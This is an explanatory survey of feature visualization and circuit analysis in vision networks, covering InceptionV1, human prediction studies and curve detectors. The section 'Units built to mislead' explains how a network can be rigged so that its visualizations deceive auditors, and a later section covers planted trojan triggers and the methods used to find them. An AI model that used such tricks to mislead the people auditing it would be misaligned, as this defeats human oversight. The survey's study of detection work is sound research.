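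Much of the work between 2009 and 2017 went into suppressing high-frequency noise. One remedy is a frequency penalty, which discourages rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi penalized a measure of these changes called total variation, and other researchers blurred the image at each step, which has a similar effect. These methods also weaken real edges. Suppose the objective for h2 becomes (x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2)². It is largest when x1 exceeds x2 by 0.5, so the penalty halves the contrast that h2 detects. The image for h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is still (1, 1), because its two pixels are equal and the penalty is zero.

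With random transformations, the researcher instead shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect after a small shift, while an eye or a curve does not. Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka introduced this jitter in their 2015 work at Google, which became known as DeepDream. DeepDream maximizes the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer, Σ aᵢ². The gradient of each term is 2aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂x, so the most active units get the most weight, and whatever the layer faintly detects in the image grows stronger.

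Researchers can also use a learned prior. They train a generator network G to turn a short list of numbers z into realistic images, and search for the z that maximizes h(G(z)). This gives the most photorealistic results, but a viewer can't easily tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

The main technical contribution of the 2017 article was to change the coordinates of the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow gradations of brightness to fine stripes, and a computer can store the strength of each wave instead of the value of each pixel. Let x = A·z, where z lists the wave strengths and the matrix A converts them to pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ · ∂h/∂x, so a step in z changes the image by

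Δx = η · A · Aᵀ · ∂h/∂x

Low frequencies carry most of the energy in photographs. Olah and colleagues scaled the coordinates so that all frequencies have equal energy, and as a result each optimization step changes broad shapes a lot and fine stripes only a little. They also removed the usual correlations between red, green and blue.

Unlike a frequency penalty, a change of coordinates leaves the maxima in place and alters only the path of the search. Because a deep network has many local maxima, the path can still affect where the search ends. Olah and colleagues were not sure whether their method only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regularizer. For most of their images, they combined it with random transformations, taking 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%.

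### Causes, correlates and mixtures

Finding the photographs that activate a unit most is much easier than optimizing an image. Olah and colleagues justified the extra effort mainly by arguing that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with those causes. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit detects.

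This advantage shrinks as the regularization gets stronger. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization, which produces adversarial noise, to dataset examples, which in effect impose the strongest constraint. Learned priors lie close to the dataset end. A generator trained on photographs has learned that eyes appear in faces, so it may add a face to the picture of a unit that detects only eyes.

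A single optimized image may also show only one of several things that activate a unit. To get a varied set, Olah and colleagues optimized several images together and added a diversity term to the objective. For each image, they computed a table of how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions p:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) · aⱼ(p)

The sum discards information about position but keeps information about which channels are active together, so the table describes something like texture or style. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images. It is larger when the images differ in style, and the optimization maximizes it together with the activation.

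For unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, simple optimization gives what looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Some of the images optimized for diversity have no eyes, and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. The dataset examples are broadly consistent with this, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Optimizing for diversity can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, or differences that don't correspond to natural categories. For a unit that responds to balls, for example, it doesn't produce one picture of a football and another of a golf ball.

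The diverse images for unit 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars. Polysemantic units like this one, which respond to several unrelated things, are a problem for the whole approach, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged in the same article that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units". They suggested treating a layer's activations as a space in which each neuron, and any combination of neurons, is a direction. Adding a neuron for black and white to one for mosaics gave a direction whose optimized image was a black-and-white mosaic.

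Earlier studies disagreed on whether the directions of single neurons are special. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful, while David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues reported that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether any were particularly meaningful.

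### Predicting a unit from its pictures

If an optimized image shows what a unit detects, a person who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it as little as possible. They then chose which of two photographs activates the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible.

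In the first experiment, ten participants were 82 ± 4% accurate with optimized reference images and 92 ± 2% accurate with ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was larger, with accuracy of 72 ± 4% for optimized images and 91 ± 3% for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the figures were 64 ± 5% and 73 ± 4%.

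Neither participants' unfamiliarity with convolutional networks nor the choice of channels explained the gap. Participants with experience of these networks did no better than others, and accuracy was not significantly higher for channels picked for their clear visualizations than for random ones.

Photographs have an advantage in this task because the images that participants must judge are also photographs. If a channel detects dogs' eyes, a participant who wrongly concludes that it detects dogs' faces will still choose correctly almost every time. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs for that purpose, but the experiment could not show whether optimized images are better at separating causes from correlates, which was their claimed advantage.

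Comments on the first study led the group to test that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). On the study's web page, they thank Olah, among others, for prompting it. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes an activation can predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

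The experiment had five conditions with 50 crowd workers each. In four of them, the nine reference images were optimized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth had no references. Accuracy was 67 ± 4% with optimized images, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds, and 60 ± 3% with none. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. The two lead researchers, who knew exactly what the task measured, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

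Choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, a simple rule that needs no references, is right 63% of the time. Optimized images therefore add little to what people can guess from the photograph itself. The experiment may be too coarse to settle this, since a fixed square that hides a dog's eye may also hide much of its face. But it does show that any advantage from optimized images is too small to appear in an ordinary intervention. Mixing photographs with optimized images, as researchers often do, didn't help either.

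These results all concern one network from 2014, and newer ones might have been easier to interpret. A larger model has more units, so its features might share units less often. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine models, the largest of which had 89 million parameters. Two of the models had been pretrained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

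None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern architectures scored somewhat lower. Photographs helped more than optimized images for every model. The gap was smaller for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which would be expected if adversarial patterns are part of what spoils the images. The comparison may be unfair to optimized images of the newer models, since researchers had developed most of the technique on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each model, but not every choice in the method.

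Their most damaging result came from a slightly harder version of the task. For two of the models, they took the photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized images as references, and it also dropped sharply with photographs as references. The activations formed a single smooth distribution, so these photographs probably did not come from a separate mode of the unit's behaviour. People shown a unit's extremes seem to learn mainly what those extremes look like.

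### Units built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone could change a network so that a unit's optimized image has nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They built a circuit of six units around InceptionV1's output for the class "feather". Let F be this original unit and D the unit for donuts. A small added network, E, outputs 1 if the input is a natural image and 0 if it is an optimized image at any stage of its production. The remaining units are

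B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a natural image, B is zero and C equals F, so A behaves as a feather unit. During optimization, C is zero and B equals D, so the gradient of A leads to a donut. With k = 10:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
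| Photograph of a donut | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized image of a donut | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Optimized image of a feather | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of input are easy to tell apart, because optimization starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on ImageNet images and on intermediate results of the optimization, and it classified 99.49% of new examples correctly. They then gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit and made each one display the picture of a different class. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, because E misclassified a few images. They also made a unit display the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained the painting.

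Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that optimized images usually produce much larger activations than any photograph does. For each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50, they added a silent unit with a bias so negative that it stays at zero for natural images. Its filter combines the original unit's filter with a strong pattern at right angles to it. As optimization raises the activation beyond its natural range, the silent unit switches on and the added pattern dominates the gradient. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical optimized images, while the network's validation accuracy did not change.

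People who trained a network themselves don't have to worry about this deception, but a regulator auditing a company's model does. Some researchers had proposed using feature visualization for such audits. The deception is not very well hidden, since units D and F keep their original pictures and someone who traced the weights back from A would find the switch. Geirhos and colleagues expect an arms race between new tricks and ways of detecting them, as has happened with adversarial examples.

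### Different paths through an ordinary network

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and optimized images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues looked for something similar in an unmodified InceptionV1. They optimized images for output classes, because it is clear what those units are supposed to detect, and recorded the activations in every layer. They then computed the rank correlation of these activations with those for photographs of the same class. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the correlation so that 1 is the average for two photographs from the same class and 0 is the average for two photographs from different classes.

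The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, where the optimized image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do. It rose only in the last third. Unusual inputs in general do not have this effect. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes, much more like others of their own class.

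Geirhos and colleagues go a little further than their evidence when they conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The correlation covers all the activations in a layer, including those caused by the background. An image meant to isolate causes should leave out background such as a sofa or grass, so defenders of the method would expect some loss of similarity. They would not expect much similarity in the earliest layers, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level details may differ. But an optimized image for a cat should at least activate the units for paws and fur, and the similarity stayed near zero well into the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to textures and patterns and then to parts of objects. The check also covered only output classes, not the hidden units for which people mostly use these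 images.

### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The last part of *Don't trust your eyes* analyzes mathematically how well anyone can use a unit's feature visualization to predict its activation on a new image. The paper's co-authors include Blair Bilodeau and Been Kim, who also worked on the impossibility theorems for attribution methods. The analysis treats a unit as a function f that gives every image x an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. It assumes a perfect feature visualization, which supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min.

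Always guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, can never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that no method of reading the visualization guarantees anything better. For any such method and any function f, there is another function f′ with exactly the same visualization for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range for some image:

error ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

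This holds for neural networks, for networks that minimize a training loss, and for functions that always increase or always decrease. In all these cases, the visualization does not even guarantee a correct guess about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For convex functions, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range instead of half.

The method can fail even for a weighted sum of two pixels. Take f(x) = x1 and f′(x) = 1 − x2. Both equal 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so a search may return the same two pictures for both. But for the image (1, 1), f is 1 and f′ is 0. Of the twelve types of function studied, the guarantee held fully only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. It held in some cases for functions that change slowly, at a known maximum rate.

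The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with the participants in Tübingen doing much better than chance. A person's way of reading the images may suit the units that training actually produces, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that a viewer can't know in advance whether a particular unit is one of these. How often training produces units that people would misread remains an open problem. The argument also applies to dataset examples, since two functions can have the same five or ten most activating photographs and behave differently on other inputs.

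Simpler units should then be easier to interpret, and weak evidence supports this. For 84 units of InceptionV1, the researchers measured how sharply the gradient turned during the ascent from a photograph. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to score higher in the human experiments, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. The correlation was weaker when measured over the whole ascent, and a different measure of linearity showed no relation to the scores.

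### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that its purpose was always to suggest hypotheses, not to prove them. *Feature Visualization* supports this reading. When diverse images suggested that a unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads might respond to fur, Olah and colleagues checked this against photographs. They described the method as one building block that needed additional tools. Borowski and colleagues describe Olah's later programme as a kind of natural science, in which researchers study one network extensively and maintain their claims until evidence refutes them. Geirhos and colleagues reach a similar position. They recommend optimized images for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples.

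The reply answers the theorem well, because the theorem concerns predictions about every possible image from the extremes alone. It also answers the fooling circuit, because a few photographs of feathers would show that the supposed donut unit does not detect donuts. It answers the human experiments less well, because a source of hypotheses should be judged by how good they are, and people formed equally good or better ones from photographs that take a fraction of the effort to find. Researchers who wanted firmer evidence turned to the weights between units.

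However, photographs from a dataset can't show how a unit responds to something the dataset doesn't contain. The human experiments tested only natural ImageNet photographs, some partly covered, so they provide little evidence about how well optimized images can show such responses.

### Searching for planted triggers

A bug that appears only with unfamiliar inputs is hard to study because nobody knows in advance what causes it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted known bugs in a ResNet-50. They continued training it on ImageNet with a few altered examples, so that certain triggers would make it output a wrong class. The network learned twelve such associations, known as trojans. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture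 of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that makes the network output "cicada". The patches worked in 92 to 98% of cases, and the objects in 31 to 43%.

Casper and colleagues gave saliency methods the easier version of the task by supplying images that already contained a patch. They computed maps with 16 methods for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19, and measured how well each map matched the patch's true location. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, which ignores the model entirely and which some maps had resembled in 2018. Even a good map would have been of limited use here, since someone who has the misclassified images may well notice the smiley face just by looking at them.

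The methods that synthesize images were given no examples of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods, including four versions of feature visualization, and added two of their own. For each trojan, people saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best method, they chose correctly 49% of the time, according to *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

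These results favour synthesis, but they don't compare the two approaches directly. The score for saliency methods was a correlation with the location of a patch, while the score for synthesis was the proportion of people who recognized a trigger. No participant tried to identify a trigger from a saliency map. The study does show that synthesis can find some bugs without data that contain them, which saliency methods can't do by design.

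Of the existing methods, robust feature-level adversaries did best on average, ahead of standard feature visualization. This method adjusts the input of an image generator until the resulting patch, pasted into photographs, makes the network output the target class. It still optimizes with a learned prior, but the objective rewards changing the network's decision about a real photograph instead of maximizing an activation.

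The 2024 competition showed why that difference matters. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow entered a method based directly on the 2017 one, with a diversity term and weaker regularization. They found that maximizing the score for a class tended to bring out strong features learned from ordinary training images and hide subtler ones such as triggers, so the highest-scoring image for "bullfrog" is likely to look like a bullfrog. They replaced the objective with one based on cosine similarity and identified three of four additional triggers that the organizers had kept secret. Jieun Yun and colleagues, who set a new record for the original twelve triggers, trained a generator to produce patches that cause the wrong output and penalized any resemblance to the target class. They also found all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

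Angus Nicolson also found all four, without generating any images. His method converts a word into a direction in the network's activation space and uses the gradient to measure how sensitive a class is to that direction. He then kept the words for which the network with trojans was more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet model. Yun's entry also used a clean model, which someone searching for an accidental bug might not have. Together, the methods in the two studies helped people find all the patches and objects, but the style triggers remained hard to identify.

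## Curve detectors: from pictures of neurons to reading the weights between them

Optimized images don't show how the network computes a unit's activation or what later layers do with it, both of which depend on the weights. Between 2018 and 2021, Chris Olah and a changing group of colleagues, first at Google and then at OpenAI, moved from making pictures of units to reading the weights between them. Along the way, they briefly combined attribution and feature visualization in one programme.

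### Attribution between hidden layers

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues argued that attribution and feature visualization complement each other. A saliency map divides responsibility among pixels, but a single pixel means little without its neighbours and is far from an idea such as "Labrador retriever". Feature visualization gives hidden units a recognizable meaning, but it does not show whether they mattered for a particular decision. They therefore applied attribution to hidden units and labelled those units with optimized images.

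Olah and Satyanarayan's group paired each channel of a hidden layer with its optimized image and called the result a semantic dictionary. With it, they could show the most active channels at one position in a photograph of a Labrador as pictures that look like a floppy ear, a snout and fur. They estimated how much a channel contributed to the class score by applying gradient times input to its activation instead of to the pixels. A user could see whether a floppy-ear channel had supported "Labrador retriever", and then which earlier channels had supported the floppy-ear channel.

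These displays had problems from both methods. Max-pooling made the gradients noisy, so for maps over positions the researchers changed the backward pass to share each gradient among the pooled inputs instead of giving it all to the largest. Guided backpropagation was unreliable because it also changed the backward pass. There were also hundreds of channels, too many to look at, so the researchers merged them into groups that applied to only one image.

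They conceded that attribution methods in general might be unreliable, but made an exception for neighbouring layers. Before the ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant, so each lower unit contributes exactly its activation times its weight. In the two-pixel network, where S = 2·h1 + h2, the hidden units contribute 1 and 0.5 to the score of 1.5 for the image (1, 0.5). These contributions add up exactly to the score, unlike gradient times input on the pixels, because no threshold lies between the hidden units and the score.

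These contributions are still specific to one image, but the weights behind them, 2 and 1, are the same for every image. Someone who knows what h1 and h2 detect can tell from the weights how the network uses them in general.

### Three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying networks in this way, unit by unit and weight by weight. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

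1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They called this universality.

They compared the list to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, and the third was badly wrong.

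The evidence for the first claim was "thousands of hours" of looking at neurons and three worked examples from InceptionV1: curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and a unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. They are useful as evidence because no one was looking for them. Curve detectors were less surprising because biologists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out.

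For the second claim, Olah and colleagues described three circuits. One builds curve detectors. Another keeps separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers before a later unit responds to both. The network could have used a unit that detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, so they were surprised that training had produced something this orderly. They also noted that more direct connections bypass the two pathways. The third circuit, for cars, illustrated a problem discussed below.

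The evidence for universality was much weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four kinds of convolutional network, and some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But two units that respond to the same photographs may detect different things, such as fur and a dog's body. To show that two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to find the same features in several layers of both and compare the weights.

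### Seven kinds of evidence for one family

*Zoom In* relied most on the curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each of these units responds to curves in a particular orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. In *Curve Detectors*, published later in 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues explained why they had chosen them. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, which researchers generally agree that networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are close enough to the input for someone to trace every connection back to the pixels.

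| Evidence | Finding | What would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Always curves, even when the objective rewards diversity | A second kind of picture |
| Dataset examples | Strong activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from imperfect curves | Strong activations without such curves |
| Synthetic curves | Strong responses only near the expected orientation | Equally strong responses to straight lines or sharp corners |
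| Rotated photographs | As the curve turns, one unit fades and the next takes over | Units whose activation doesn't follow the orientation |
| Weights from earlier layers | Lines and smaller curves, arranged so as to detect a larger curve | No such arrangement, or another one for a different pattern |
| Use by later layers | Detectors of circles, spirals and curved surfaces use the units | Use mainly by features that have nothing to do with curves |
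| Hand-set weights | A network written from the theory behaves much like the original | A network that fails to detect curves |

Any of these tests could in principle have refuted the claim, but some were unlikely to do so even if it was false. Cammarata and colleagues write that they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance. If the optimized images and top photographs suggested the hypothesis, they were unlikely to refute it. Use by later layers is also a fairly weak test, because many objects have curved parts and a detector of something else might feed the same units.

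The synthetic curves were a harder test of whether the units detect curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 3b:379 show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector, but a clock detector should have ignored a plain drawn arc with no hands or numerals. The rotation test was similarly demanding, since the optimized image of one unit doesn't guarantee that its neighbour will take over as the curve turns.

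However, drawings can only test the triggers someone thinks to draw. To rule out an unsuspected second trigger, researchers need to examine photographs from the whole range of activations, or the weights. Examining the weights would also let them detect units like the ones Geirhos and colleagues built to mislead. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second trigger in the curve units, but they did not understand the role of many small weights. They concluded that any other trigger must be rare or weak, which seems about right.

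### What one curve detector responds to

*Curve Detectors* covers ten units, but most of the work with photographs concerned only one, 3b:379. That unit's average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it is active in 11% of cases. Its activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

Cammarata sampled more than 800 image patches evenly across the unit's activation range and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. He labelled each patch as a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve more than 45 degrees off, or unrelated. The labels matched the activations well. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the most negative values before the ReLU came from curves in opposing orientations. The sample included the middle of the range, where the participants in Tübingen had done badly when they saw only the extremes.

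The result is less clear when the patches are weighted by how common they are. Strong activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, since even a small error rate produces many mislabelled images in a very common category. They then calculated how much each activation level contributes to the unit's average output by multiplying the activation by its probability. Suppose a unit outputs 10 in 9% of cases, 200 in 1% and nothing otherwise. The weak activations contribute 0.9 to the average and the rare strong ones 2, so the strong ones matter more to the layers above. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

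The remaining 45% were images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. To find out what the unit had responded to, the researchers multiplied the activations in the layer below by the weights into 3b:379 and optimized an image for the resulting mixture of units. These images often showed faint curves that he had missed, and the article therefore calls the unit a "superhuman curve detector". This is plausible, but the units that feed 3b:379 mainly detect lines and smaller curves, so an image optimized for them will probably contain lines and curves whatever was in the photograph. It would have been better to have a second person label the same patches.

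The drawn curves gave clearer results, with some raising the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Cammarata and colleagues also used angles to test whether the unit responds to any shape with the right orientation. It responded when either side of the angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle was most like a curve. The response grew as they rounded the corner.

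The same drawings showed that the units are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move their activation by several standard deviations. The range of orientations the ten units cover also has gaps, two of them large. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill these gaps, so the family is less neat than the basic description suggests.

### How to read a weight

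In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects two channels, with one weight for each relative position. InceptionV1 uses 5 by 5 grids between the smaller curve detectors in mixed3a and the full ones in mixed3b. When the earlier unit is active at a given position, it excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A reader can't interpret the 25 weights without knowing what the earlier unit detects.

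When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along the curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. At every point along the large curve, a small piece of curve that fits there excites the later detector. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative.

A reduced version with invented numbers shows what the inhibition does. Let aᵢ be the activation of an aligned detector at position i on an arch, and bᵢ the activation of an opposed detector at the same place. The arch has three positions, and the later unit computes

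C = ReLU((a₁ + a₂ + a₃) − (b₁ + b₂ + b₃))

| Image | Sum of a | Sum of b | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arch | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The same shape upside down | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| An arch with one opposed piece in place of an aligned one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A busy texture with both kinds of curve everywhere | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the texture would activate the unit as strongly as the arch does. Someone who reads the weights can predict, before testing the unit, that it will not respond to such a texture.

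Reading weights this way still requires names for the units. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compared an unexplained network to a computer program whose variables have no meaningful names, and he used optimized images as the names. For early layers, the argument no longer has to depend on these images, because a researcher can check each name against the layer below. First-layer weights apply directly to pixels, so anyone can see that a filter detects an edge. The second layer combines these known edges, and later layers build on it in the same way. The grids in the published figures are a simplification, because they multiply two successive sets of weights and ignore a ReLU in between.

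Any two curve detectors whose orientations differ by 30 degrees are also connected by much the same pattern of weights, rotated to match the orientation of the pair. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as many transformed copies of one feature, connected by symmetric weights. Nobody built this symmetry into InceptionV1, so its presence is evidence that the description reflects something real in the network. The symmetry also makes the curve circuit's roughly 50,000 weights easier to study, because someone who understands one copy can derive most of the others by rotating it.

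### Writing the circuit by hand

Olah and Cammarata tested their understanding of the algorithm by writing a small Python program that used it, instead of training, to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. The layers build from edge filters to short lines, then to longer lines and small curves, and finally to full curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they and their colleagues compared these artificial units with those in InceptionV1 on drawn curves, and found that they "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations.

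However, the hand-written units lacked the natural units' tolerance of changes in colour and texture. The theory therefore covers how the network puts curves together but leaves out much of what makes the detectors work on photographs. Drawn curves are the easiest test for a network that handles only shape. The result also shows only that the algorithm can detect curves, which another algorithm might do too. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this one comes from the network's weights.

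Editing a trained network tests that more directly. Olah removed the unit for right-facing heads and necks from the dog circuit, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. *Zoom In* had proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Such a prediction can fail even when the pictures look convincing. Olah and colleagues saw this as the standard of a natural science, unlike benchmarks and user studies, which measure whether a method is useful.

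### When one weight serves several features

Polysemantic units are a much bigger problem for reading weights than for making pictures. Diverse optimized images of InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 can show both the cats and the cars that excite it, but a weight from 4e:55 to a later unit is a single number. If that number is positive, the later unit might be using the evidence for cats or for cars, and the other signal might be interference that another weight cancels. If each of two connected units has five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

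The third circuit in *Zoom In* suggests that mixing features in one unit serves a purpose. In the layer mixed4c, one unit detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, even though the network had already separated the two. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and proposed that it saves units. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish them.

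By mid-2020, according to Olah, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. The early layers contain 1,056 neurons, so the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. The curve units are in the early layers, a few layers from the pixels. They respond to one thing, and nearly all their inputs also have names.

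### How far ten units can carry the claims

The curve studies give very strong evidence that at least some hidden units detect a nameable property of the image, and that people can explain how the weights produce this. Many researchers doubted this in 2020, when several studies suggested that networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns people can't see. Cammarata and colleagues said that persuading sceptics of this one case would already be a substantial step.

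The curve detector studies do not show that most units are like this. The researchers chose the curve units because they were tractable, and chose the network for a similar reason. The 2018 article used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though the group did not know why. Later experiments in Tübingen found no newer model whose units were easier to interpret. Cammarata and colleagues also expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They reply that the basics of most families are visible within seconds, and that the extra months only added depth. But the quick method is to look at optimized images and photographs, and the months of work were supposed to check that method.

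Universality has held up reasonably well for curves. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah repeated that his team had found curve detectors in every vision model it had examined. But his 2020 slides mention some networks trained to play Atari games that seemed largely to lack meaningful features. The training data may matter a good deal, since curves are very common in photographs.

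### Later work on vision models

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They found units that respond to a subject in several forms, such as one for Spider-Man that responds to photographs, drawings and the written word "spider". This extended the first claim to a much more capable model, mostly using optimized images and dataset examples. CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but they found neither a unit for the city nor a circuit that explained how the model did this. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) studied a related question, about changes in size instead of rotation, in a network with skip connections.

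Other researchers automated the search for circuits. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removed weights while preserving a unit's activations on selected images. For a circle detector, arcs at different rotations needed separate weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared them. This fits *Zoom In*'s description of circles built from curves. Pruning also helped separate the circuits behind a polysemantic unit's responses to terriers and metal cylinders. The researchers extracted one circuit for each kind of image. As a control, they split the images randomly in half and extracted a circuit for each half. These two circuits were nearly identical, so splitting the images doesn't by itself produce separate circuits.

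Researchers have since used pruning to find circuits for whole output classes. Andrade (2025) extracted a sparse circuit for each ImageNet category and replaced the original output unit with it. Average accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough for 85% of the original score on this kind of test. With 13.3% of the connections, the median score peaked at 188% of the original, perhaps because pruning had removed competing pathways that inhibit the class. A circuit that scores nearly twice as high as the original network does not faithfully represent it. Even a circuit with 5% of the connections may have far too many for anyone to read the way Cammarata read the curve weights.

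The most direct follow-up to the curve detector work is Gorton (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors in orientations that the ten units did not cover. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable also contributed to interpretable features. This is good evidence for the first claim in *Zoom In* as worded, that features correspond to directions, and against the practice of treating each neuron as a feature.

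*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to later layers, where polysemantic units had blocked the original work. The researchers removed a feature's direction from one layer, found which direction changed most in the next, and matched that direction to a known feature. One of the resulting circuits links features for animals facing left and right, much like the dog circuit of 2020. This procedure shows which features affect each other, which is less than reading the algorithm from the weights.

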